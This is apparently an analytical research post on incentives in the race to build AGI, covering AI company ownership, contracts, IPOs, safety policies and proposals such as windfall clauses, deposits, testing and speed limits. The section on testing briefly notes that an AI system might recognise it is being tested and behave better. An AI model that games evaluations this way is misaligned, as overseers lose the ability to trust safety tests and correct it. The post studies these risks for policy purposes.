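Under the new arrangement, investors gave up part of the profit from moderate success in exchange for most of the profit from extreme success. It pays them the same as the old, capped arrangement when profits total about $368 billion. Once the caps were reached, investors and staff would have received nothing from another dollar of profit, whereas they now receive 74 cents.

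In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, that makes owners much more willing to take risks. Suppose AGI would earn OpenAI $10 trillion, and its investors and staff count a disaster as a $1 trillion loss. Their enmity, V/(V + D), then rises from 0.21 to 0.88.

However, the nonprofit controlled OpenAI before the change and still does, and its share of a $10 trillion windfall fell from 97 to 26 percent. If its directors really decide how fast OpenAI goes, they now have less financial incentive to win. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. If he is right, the incentive that matters is that of the other shareholders, who now stand to gain more from winning.

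### A contract that changed at AGI

For years, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, stood to lose money if OpenAI achieved AGI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology "short of A.G.I." (Fortune, 2019). If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this too early (Fortune, 2025).

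The software developer Simon Willison follows the clause through its later versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). He cites a news report that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could earn the maximum profit of about $100 billion due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Microsoft would therefore have kept its rights until OpenAI was able to pay those investors in full.

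Under the October 2025 terms (OpenAI, 2025), an independent expert panel would have to confirm any claim to have reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. It also became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI, which could add another competitor to the race.

OpenAI still had to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, 20 percent according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, until the panel confirmed AGI. On revenue of $50 billion a year, that confirmation would have saved OpenAI $10 billion a year. The saving is small next to a windfall, but it was a direct contractual reward for reaching AGI sooner.

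OpenAI (2026) announced in April that the payments would instead run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technology's progress. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer had any effect. Microsoft now stands to gain from AGI mainly as a shareholder. Under the original clause, it might have preferred very profitable AI that stopped just short of AGI, but it no longer has that reason to want AGI delayed.

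### What the owners hold now

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion and made billionaires of its seven cofounders and many employees (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Anthropic (2026) put the total raised at about $119.5 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies. Existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of their shares in the offering, so nearly all of their wealth still depends on how the company does.

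*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that the founders will also keep most of the control over Anthropic through a special class of share. With the employees' support, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

OpenAI has delayed listing its shares until the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). In September 2026 investors offered to value it at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). In November it was reportedly raising $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). By December it was seeking at most $20 billion, down from $30 billion,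 because investors had shown less interest than it expected (EconoTimes 2026).

A 1 percent stake in Anthropic is worth $15 billion on paper, and would be worth $150 billion if the company became ten times as valuable. But the company could dilute that stake by issuing new shares, or a government could tax or take over a business that had come to dominate the economy. OpenAI once warned that it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

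These valuations don't show that investors expect a windfall. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a steady profit of $75 billion a year, which is less than Apple already earns, is worth $1.5 trillion. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, investors are paying about 22 times its yearly revenue, which is high but not absurd for a company growing so fast. If profits stayed level, those more than 50 years away would make up less than a tenth of the company's value at the same discount rate.

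People betting on AGI could also produce the same prices. The journalist Garrison Lovely used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates to value a successful OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, a calculation that Mowshowitz calls "deeply silly". An investor who believed that figure and thought OpenAI would otherwise be worthless would value the company at $1.25 trillion if they gave it about a 4 percent chance of success.

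### What the spending shows

AI companies have committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. A year later, Anthropic's prospectus listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, almost 12 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

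Spending on this scale is not necessarily wasteful. Companies that each buy chips aren't duplicating anything if customers use all of them, and the demand appears to be real. Altman wrote in his 2025 letter that OpenAI had to limit how much people used its systems and run them slowly. Oreskovic reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year rose from $2.5 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in 2026.

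Duplication is harder to judge in research. If a company spends $100 billion on computing, half of it on research, and a third of that research repeats a rival's work, then about $17 billion goes to duplicated research. An outsider who knows only the total can't work out either fraction.

An AI company that falls behind loses less of its investment than the losers in Loury's patent race, who get nothing for what they spent. It can still use its data centres to serve customers or rent them to the winner, though it would have to do this fairly soon because its chips lose value as better ones appear.

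Spending that follows rivals' progress more closely than customers' demand would be better evidence of a race. Cockburn and Henderson looked for such a pattern in drug companies' internal records, but a similar test for AI would need records that AI companies keep private. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. That hints at a race, but Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so it had not been spending wildly.

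### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more careful than the other company.

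The reasoning resembles David Tan's argument that one side's caution can't remove a danger the other side creates anyway. But a second dangerous system can add to the danger from the first. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing the second raises the risk from 10 to 19 percent. The second adds no risk only if both would fail in the same circumstances. The promise to remain more careful than the rival is valuable because two companies that both kept it couldn't keep undercutting each other on safety.

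Anthropic once promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus likewise says that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do.

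Some of OpenAI's other commitments discourage racing. Under its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release without giving a formal reason, and it must not consider competitive pressure, market timing or shareholders' returns. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original restructuring plan, notes that the attorneys general required most of the improvements to that plan, so OpenAI can't drop them without risking legal action.

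OpenAI also still promises to join forces with a safety-conscious rival if that rival has a good chance of building AGI within two years. The promise could end a race between two companies, and it might soon apply if AGI is as close as the companies' leaders suggest. But OpenAI would have to regard the rival as safety-conscious, and Mowshowitz doesn't expect OpenAI to merge with Anthropic.

There is some evidence that competition has made AI companies less careful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automated tests can finish sooner without being worse, but they mostly find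 problems that somebody has already thought to look for.

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike's complaint about computing power is more useful evidence than his complaint about priorities, because the race models predict that companies will take resources from safety research, whereas staff at any organisation may disagree with its priorities. Leike then joined Anthropic. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), that company has since fallen out bitterly with many early supporters in the safety movement that helped create it.

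Critics in McQue (2026), *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, expect the stock market to test Anthropic's commitment to safety. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to find out whether the people who can pause a release would keep that power after a missed revenue target. A delayed release might cost more through a fall in the share price than through lost sales. Anthropic has revenue of about $5.7 billion a month, so losing a tenth of one month's revenue would cost it about $570 million. If the delay also made investors think Anthropic was falling behind, and its shares fell by 1 percent, its owners would lose $15 billion.

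### What the leaders said at Davos

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added, "I think that would be better for the world." Fudenberg and Koh think the exchange suggests that each company would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do too, which would make the race a coordination game.

But Amodei's doubts about enforcement fit a prisoner's dilemma better than a coordination game, in which the companies would need good information about one another more than they would need penalties.

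Companies also give up nothing by making these statements while no general pause is on offer. The statements would be stronger evidence if a company had made its offer binding, for example by agreeing in advance to stop on a set date if named rivals signed the same contract. Still, a leader who thought only about winning would have little reason to say that a slower race would be better.

### Other reasons to hurry

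AI companies would probably be in a hurry even without the prospect of AGI. A company whose revenue grows twelvefold in a year wants more computing power and better products as soon as possible, and it loses customers if its rivals' products are better. Ordinary demand could explain much of the spending on data centres. It is a weaker explanation for releasing a model before testing is finished, because most customers would hardly notice a month's delay unless a rival had something better to offer.

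Rivalry with China is another reason. Altman's letter said that OpenAI wanted "democratic AI" to win over "authoritarian AI". An American company with only that aim would want other American companies to do well too, and would gladly share research with them or let the strongest one lead. The aim therefore doesn't explain why these companies compete so fiercely with one another. A government, however, could want them to compete in the hope that this would keep the country ahead.

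The oldest motive in the race to build AGI may be the belief that one would build it more safely than one's rivals. Olson writes that Elon Musk saw OpenAI as a counterweight to DeepMind because he feared Google would control any AGI DeepMind built. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares to sell, so fear of a rival winning was enough to start a new competitor without any promise of wealth. But OpenAI needed more money for computing power, so it turned to investors four years later.

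These motives are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same decision. An executive who wants to please customers, beat China, keep AGI out of careless hands and become very rich has four reasons to release the next model soon. Gan's estimate of the prize's effect doesn't separate these motives either.

Different things would weaken each motive. Sharing the winnings would do little to reassure someone who fears a rival's carelessness, but proof that the rival was careful might reassure them. A company that only wanted to serve its customers could accept a rule that slowed every company equally, since none would lose customers to another.

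### Is the prize winner-take-all?

The market for AI in late 2026 was not winner-take-all. OpenAI had a long head start with ChatGPT, but by August Anthropic was overtaking it on revenue, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Both companies were worth more than a trillion dollars by November. In April, Willison described a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as "almost on the frontier" at a fraction of the price. Even Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank was investing $30 billion in OpenAI, predicted in 2024 that four companies would make trillion-dollar profits from AI.

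Some of the rivals also own shares in others. Google, which develops its own leading models, held roughly 14 percent of Anthropic in June 2026 and had promised it up to $40 billion more, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, and both Microsoft and the chip company Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in November. In a pure winner-take-all race, funding a rival would make sense only if the investor got a large share of the rival's winnings.

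Google loses less if Anthropic wins because it owns a stake in Anthropic, but the effect is small. In Tan's example, where the first to deploy takes the whole prize, rivals deploy once the prize passes 1.25. If Google would receive 14 percent of Anthropic's prize, its own threshold rises only to about 1.45. Google also cannot use its latest share purchase to make Anthropic more careful, because the shares Anthropic sold to its technology partners carry no votes.

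Many companies share the AI market today, but one could still win it later if AI that speeds up AI research lets the leader improve faster than rivals can copy it. In that case, past changes of leader would be a poor guide to the future. Anthropic has warned that it will lose to rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI, which suggests that its leaders take this possibility seriously.

Investors could value Anthropic and OpenAI highly whether they expect a single winner or a market that both can share. If AGI were worth $15 trillion to a single winner, and each company had a 10 percent chance of being that winner, each would be worth $1.5 trillion. They could also be worth that much if both were certain to build large, lasting businesses. If one of them made a breakthrough, the other's value should fall sharply in a winner-take-all race, but might fall only a little, or even rise, in a growing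 market that both can share. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and OpenAI's do not trade publicly yet, so investors have had little chance to show which outcome they expect.

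## Proposals to share the prize, attach conditions to it or limit speed

If a huge prize for the winner makes AI companies rush, they could agree to share it, so that each gains less from beating the others. Governments could instead let a company collect the prize only if its system is safe, or limit how fast all companies develop AI.

### Giving part of the windfall away

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any profit so large that only a transformation of the economy could produce it. As with an income tax, each rate would apply only to the profit within its bracket. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

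In their example, a company that earns a profit of $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion owes $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. A company whose profits equalled half of world output would owe about 44 percent of them. Since every bracket's rate is below 100 percent, a company always gains by earning more. Under OpenAI's former profit cap, every dollar above a limit went to the nonprofit.

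O'Keefe and his co-authors wanted the money to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to reduce inequality. Bova and colleagues showed that the same promise could also make a race safer. They added it to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. In that model, rivals give up safety to win, and enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with disaster.

Let τ be the share of the prize that every company pledges, and k how bad the companies find the donations compared with disaster. If k is 0, a company values the donations as much as money it keeps, and if k is 1, they are as bad as a disaster. Winning safely is then worth 1 − τk instead of 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − k), because the loser values the donations too. Comparing the two shows that the companies behave as if their enmity were

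e(1 − τ) / (1 − τk)

Suppose there are two rival companies, their enmity, e, is 1 and the maximum capability, μ, is 0.5. Without a pledge, the average risk of disaster is about 83 percent. If both companies pledge half of the prize to causes they value fully, their effective enmity falls to 0.5 and the risk falls to 67 percent. If k is 0.5, the risk falls only to 75 percent, and if k is 1, it doesn't fall at all. The pledge therefore works better if the companies have some say in where the money goes.

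The size of the pledge matters even more. In the $5 trillion example, the original brackets take about 10 percent of the profit, which would lower the risk only from 83 to about 82 percent. A clause meant to slow a race would need much higher rates than one meant to help the unemployed.

### Would companies sign, and would the winner pay?

A company can end up better off by giving money away if doing so makes disaster less likely. In the example with k = 0.5, each company's expected payoff rises from 0.083 to 0.125, even though it values the donations at only half of what it gives up. Bova and colleagues found that companies gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous.

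A company might still prefer to keep its own winnings while its rivals sign. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that a company that refuses can't benefit from its rivals' signatures. But this rule also lets a single company, perhaps in another country, block the whole agreement.

In their model, however, a clear leader needn't wait for the others to make a pledge. Suppose e = 1, the lead is 0.2, and only the leader pledges half of the prize to causes the rival values fully. The rival then gets something even if it loses, so the leader can raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4.

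Signing the promise looked cheap in 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a company had a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, and estimated the promise's expected cost, after discounting, at $649 million in 2010 dollars. That was about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They also argued that American courts would allow the promise, because judges consider whether a gift was reasonable when the directors agreed to it, not how much it eventually cost.

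Both arguments are weaker for a company that expects AGI soon. If it gave itself a 10 percent chance of reaching the same profits within ten years, the promise would cost it about $188 billion at the same 10 percent discount rate. Directors would find it harder to describe that sum as ordinary philanthropy.

Making the winner pay is the harder problem. Bova and colleagues found that companies would rarely want to leave the agreement after learning who was ahead. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.2, and k is 0.5. If every company pledges 89 percent of the prize, the leader can be completely safe, and its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.56. This gives it a reason to keep the promise during the race, but once it has won with a safe system, it has already had the benefit of the agreement and would gain by keeping the money.

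O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could avoid paying through loopholes and accounting tricks, or simply break the contract. Bova and colleagues add that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Companies could reduce this danger by handing over shares now instead of promising cash later. The new owners would already have legal title and perhaps votes, though a winner that could defy the courts could also ignore its shareholders.

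A tax would bind companies that never volunteered, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might be better than a windfall clause. But a clause needs the consent of only a few companies instead of a political majority, and it can send money abroad, which most taxes don't do.

### Paying the runner-up

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan suggests using a windfall clause to pay the loser. In his model, two sides can each deploy an AGI at a cost of I, and they deploy too early because each would rather lead than follow. He calculated the runner-up's share, S, at which they would wait until deployment was worth the risk to both of them together:

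S = (1 − q)D / (I + 2(1 − q)D)

With I = 1, q = 0.8 and D = 10, the right share is 40 percent. It raises the prize at which the rivals deploy from 1.25 to 6.25, where the leader also breaks even, so neither side deploys at an expected loss. If D is 100, the right share is about 49 percent. A worse catastrophe requires a more equal split, but the share never exceeds half.

Giving the same 40 percent to charity would raise the threshold only to about 2.1. A dollar paid to the runner-up makes leading worth a dollar less and following worth a dollar more, so it narrows the gap by two dollars. A dollar given to charity narrows the gap by only one dollar, as long as both sides value the charity equally. A donation would therefore have to be 80 percent to have the same effect as a 40 percent payment to the runner-up.

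Somebody would have to decide who the runner-up is. If any company could claim the money by coming second, new companies might join the race to get it. The contract could instead name the recipients in advance, but a company sure of a large payment might stop doing research. Rivals could also exchange shares. If two companies each owned 40 percent of the other, the loser would automatically receive 40 percent of the winner's profits. Google's 14 percent stake in Anthropic is a small, one-way example.

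These proposals assume that the prize can be divided. Bova and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and add that the prize could be market share or economic power instead of money. But if the winner of an AGI race gained military control over its rival, 40 percent of the profits would be poor compensation for the rival, and it is hard to see how the winner could share that control.

### Does sharing weaken effort?

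One objection is that companies will work less hard for a smaller reward. Bova and colleagues can't test this, because each company's capability is fixed in their model. In Loury's model of a patent race, firms choose how much to spend on research, so it can be used to test the objection.

In the earlier example, two firms compete for $100 million, and the invention is worth the same to society. They spend about $12.3 million each and take 2.9 years on average, which leaves society with about $63 million. If each has promised half the prize to charity, they spend about $6.1 million each and take 4.1 years on average. Society is left with about $71 million, because the money saved on research is worth more than the lost time.

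The objection is right if the invention has large spillovers. If the invention were worth $450 million to society, the two firms would already be spending about the right amount, and the pledge would reduce what society keeps from about $369 million to $362 million. The loss is small because the firms would still work fairly hard for half the prize. These figures leave out the risk of catastrophe, which would be a further reason to accept a delay.

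Paying the runner-up can weaken effort more than giving to charity, since each firm may wait for the other to do the work. A large share can also delay AGI for too long. In Tan's example, when the prize is 10, a share of 45 percent stops both sides from deploying, even though together they would gain from deploying. Tan thinks it may be right to err toward delay, because a delay, unlike a catastrophe, is recoverable. However, the delay would be irreversible for people who died waiting for a cure.

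### A deposit that a reckless company loses

A regulator could make unsafe deployment more expensive instead of making victory less valuable. Ordinary lawsuits would not work if an AGI killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue. Tan therefore proposes that a company deposit a large sum before deployment. It would lose the money if it deployed without a certificate from independent safety assessors, whether or not an accident followed.

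In his formula, the leader pays an extra penalty, F, if its AGI is unsafe. The follower doesn't pay it, so it doesn't cancel out in the way that D does. With no share for the runner-up, rivals deploy once the prize is above

(I + (1 − q)F) / q

This matches the social optimum when F is 2D, because each of the two sides loses D. With D = 10, the penalty is 20. But a company pays it only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20 percent of the time, so the expected penalty is 4. Under the certificate rule, a company that deployed without permission would certainly lose its deposit, so a deposit of 4 would deter it just as well.

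The table shows how the proposals change the prize at which rivals deploy in Tan's example.

| Arrangement | Rivals deploy above |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 1.25 |
| 40 percent to charity | 2.1 |
| Penalty of 5 | 2.5 |
| 40 percent to the runner-up | 6.25 |
| Penalty of 20 | 6.25 |
| Penalty of 5 and 30 percent to the runner-up | 6.25 |

The last row shows why Tan recommends using the two together. A modest penalty combined with a loser's share below 40 percent can work as well as a very large penalty alone or a 40 percent share alone.

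No company could post a deposit large enough to cover human extinction. Anthropic had $131 billion after it went public, which might cover a serious accident but only a tiny part of a $100 trillion catastrophe. Tan accepts this and argues that a smaller deposit would still help, because the same flaws in a system could cause either an accident or a catastrophe. He also concedes that a company might gladly forfeit its deposit in return for lasting dominance. If the contestants are countries, there is no regulator with authority over them to hold the money.

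### Paying only for what passes a test

A customer or government can also refuse to pay until a product has passed a safety test. Companies may still hurry, but they are less likely to profit from a dangerous product.

Suppose a careful company's system is safe 95 percent of the time and a hurried company's 80 percent, and hurrying raises a company's chance of finishing first from 50 to 65 percent. The test passes every safe system and one unsafe system in ten. A hurried company then finishes first and passes 53 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for a careful one, so companies still have a reason to hurry. The test helps mainly by keeping unsafe systems off the market, since only about 2.4 percent of the hurried systems that pass are unsafe, compared with 20 percent of all hurried systems.

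The race for a COVID-19 vaccine worked this way. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer and its partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised or approved the vaccine. The FDA wanted a vaccine to prevent at least half of the cases that would otherwise occur, and it asked companies to follow volunteers for a median of two months after their last dose. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. In the main analysis, 162 people in the placebo group fell ill, compared with 8 in the vaccine group.

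The FDA authorised Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Much of the speed came from spending money in ways that didn't weaken the trials. Companies manufactured doses before they had the trial results, and would have thrown them away if the vaccine had failed. The US government also ordered from several companies, so the prize was far from winner-take-all. Moderna's vaccine was authorised a week after Pfizer's, and the company still sold the government the 100 million doses the government had ordered.

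Even this test missed a rare harm. In April 2021 American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after finding six cases of a rare and dangerous blood clot among nearly seven million recipients. A trial with tens of thousands of volunteers had little chance of detecting it.

An AGI would be much harder to test than a vaccine. Doctors can count how many people fall ill, but there is no agreed measure of whether an AGI would stay under human control. An AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better. Regulators could stop the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases because each dose affected one person, but a single release of a dangerous AGI might be impossible to reverse. An AGI could also cause harm inside the company before anyone had tested it. A reward for passing a final test wouldn't reduce that danger, and could increase it by encouraging companies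 to reach the test sooner.

### A fund that the companies pay for themselves

Deposits and tests need an authority that can force companies to comply. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary alternative. A neutral organisation would help rival laboratories share computing power, data and some discoveries. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on AI safety research.

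Laboratories would take part if the fee were lower than both the gain from a deal and the cost of arranging one themselves. A laboratory that later bypassed the organisation to avoid the fee would lose access to future deals. Kapelko argues that this threat would work well among a few companies that expect to deal with one another again.

The cooperation would also bring AGI sooner, so Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected harm that each deal adds. For example, if a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a deal raised its probability by 0.01 percentage points, the fee would be $10 billion. Laboratories might refuse most deals with fees that high, which would avoid the added danger but leave the fund with little money.

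Kapelko also warns that some safety research makes AI more capable. If too much of the fund went to such work, each deal would speed up the race more than it improved safety, and more deals wouldn't help.

### Slowing down alone or together

A limit on speed could work even if the prize stayed the same. Gan simulated three companies and compared several ways of imposing such a limit. At full speed, each company puts half of its computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

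Suppose one company cuts that share to 0.06 percent, the level that would be best for all three together. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This is about 27 percent of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. Most of it comes from removing the careful company's own third of the danger, which would lower the risk to about 61 percent even if its rivals hadn't slowed. The careful company's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 1 percent.

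In this model, a voluntary promise by all three companies to slow down wouldn't last, because each could gain by speeding up again once the others had slowed down too. Gan therefore compares these outcomes with rules that companies can't opt out of.

| Measure | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full race | 50% | 75% |
| One company slows down | 0.06%, rivals 35% | 57% |
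| Every company puts 25% into safety research | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule that delays AI by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The third row shows a safety rule that lets companies choose their speed. Under it, they put five times as much of their computing power into safety research as before, then use some of the extra safety to race faster. The rule still lowers the risk slightly more than a near-complete halt by one company does. If audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent if companies kept their old speed, but faster racing would bring it back up to 66 percent.

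Full publication would slow the companies as much as the strictest common rule. If every company published each discovery immediately, none could get ahead, so there would be no contest for the prize. Each company's research would also advance everyone's systems, so it would take into account all the danger its work added. The companies would therefore each choose the pace that was best for all of them.

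Real companies would be tempted to keep their best discoveries secret. Gan notes that even a short delay before publication gives a company a head start and restores part of the contest. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which his model leaves out, and anyone who wanted to use the discoveries for harm.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. As Gan describes the text, each company promises four layers of protection. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team will check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will examine them, and an independent board committee will oversee the results. The companies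 will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord is voluntary, contains no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. The companies say they are "committed to doing this" and acknowledge that governments might later turn the four layers into law.

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change this. He accepts that the audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, as in the third row of the table, but his model can't show how well they would work in practice. The companies also don't have to publish the audit results.

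Supporters have a different aim. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pointed to several layers of audits and controls and stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. An accord could build that confidence without slowing anyone down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord's terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

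The accord could still make stronger measures easier to introduce. Tan's deposits would need independent assessors to certify that a system was safe, and a speed limit would need inspectors who could see how a company used its computing power. The outside auditors might learn to do some of this work, but at present a company that failed an audit would not lose a deposit or the right to release its model.

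### Antitrust law and foreign rivals

A common speed limit resembles a cartel if the companies set it themselves. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back better products, and Gan's common rule does not account for what customers lose by waiting. The law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan cites, thinks even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

American law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which courts weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and joint standards instead of banning them outright. He would treat agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. A limit set by law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule,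 not making a private deal. Exchanging large blocks of shares to pay the runner-up would need similar scrutiny, because companies that own much of each other have less reason to compete on price.

An American law would not bind a Chinese company. If American companies were about a year ahead, Congress could adopt the version of Gan's rule that delays AI by at most a year. In his simulation, that version lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent. But that figure leaves out the risk that a foreign company causes a catastrophe in the meantime, and a one-year lead is hard to measure.

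A longer delay would probably need a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that countries halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risks, while people keep access to today's safe applications. Governments have discussed much less. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support, allies, and maybe the Nobel* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, talked in May 2026 about "possibly working together for guardrails" in areas such as biological, nuclear and cyber risks. Such guardrails could make AI harder to misuse without slowing either country.

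A country that is behind would also want something in return for giving up its chance to win. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that sending part of the windfall abroad would make countries compete less fiercely for it. In Tan's example, this would mean promising the losing country 40 percent of the prize, and that country would have to trust the winner to pay.

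## Whether the promise of a large future share buys useful innovation

Promising AGI's builders a vast share of future wealth makes sense only if four things are true: they would otherwise collect too little of AGI's value to make building it worthwhile; the promise makes them try harder; their extra effort produces something society wants; and that effort doesn't cause harm that outweighs the benefit.

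People also argue that builders deserve a large share because they created the wealth. Unlike the incentive argument, this claim doesn't depend on what the reward makes people do. Someone who rescues a drowning child may deserve a medal she never expected, and the police may pay a criminal for information although he deserves nothing.

### Paying for the project and paying for the race

Nordhaus estimates that innovators have kept only about 2 percent of the value of new technology on average, which supports the first premise in general. But 2 percent of an enormous benefit may be enough to justify the investment. Suppose building AGI costs each of three companies $1 trillion, and each has a one-in-three chance of winning. They would break even on average with a prize of $3 trillion, while a company without rivals would need only $1 trillion. If there were an even chance that nobody succeeded,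 the prize would have to be twice as large in both cases.

A prize of $10 trillion would leave each of the three competitors with an expected profit of about $2.3 trillion. They would have built AGI for a smaller prize, so the extra money mostly attracts more rivals and makes a lead more valuable. Nobody knows the real figures for AGI. But ordinary business growth could explain what investors have paid for shares in AI companies, so much of the work would probably go ahead without the promise of a large share of the far future.

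### What a month's lead is worth

Suppose the three companies are level and the winner takes $10 trillion. In Gan's main simulation, each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against each rival by 1.078. A one-month lead raises a company's chance of winning from 33.3 to 35 percent, which is worth about $170 billion. At a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, getting the whole prize a month sooner is worth $25 billion, but a company with a one-in-three chance of winning gains about $8 billion of that. About 95 percent of the company's gain from the lead therefore comes from reducing its rivals' chances of winning.

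Society gets AGI a month sooner. If AGI is worth no more to society than the $10 trillion prize, that month is worth $25 billion, and the company gains seven times as much from its speed as society does. But if society's gain is fifty times the prize, roughly what Nordhaus's estimate implies, the month is worth $1.25 trillion, and the company's reward for speed looks far too small. Even if all three companies spent everything a lead was worth to them and none got ahead, they would spend about $530 billion in total to bring society a benefit worth $1.25 trillion.

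The risk of catastrophe changes this result. If a catastrophe would destroy the whole gain from AGI, getting AGI a month sooner is worthwhile only if it raises that risk by less than about 0.25 percentage points. This limit does not depend on the size of the gain, because the value of the month and the loss from a catastrophe both grow in proportion to it. If a catastrophe would also destroy things people already have, and they value those as much as everything AGI would bring, the limit falls to about 0.125 points.

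The company's own limit is about twenty times society's. A month's lead raises its expected winnings by about 5 percent, so if those winnings are all it has to lose, it will accept up to about 5 percentage points of extra risk. In the milder of Gan's two scenarios, where the risk at full speed is 25 percent, one company speeding up by a month lowers everyone's chance of survival by about 0.6 percent. The company in this example would accept that trade even though society should refuse it.

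### How much the last trillion adds

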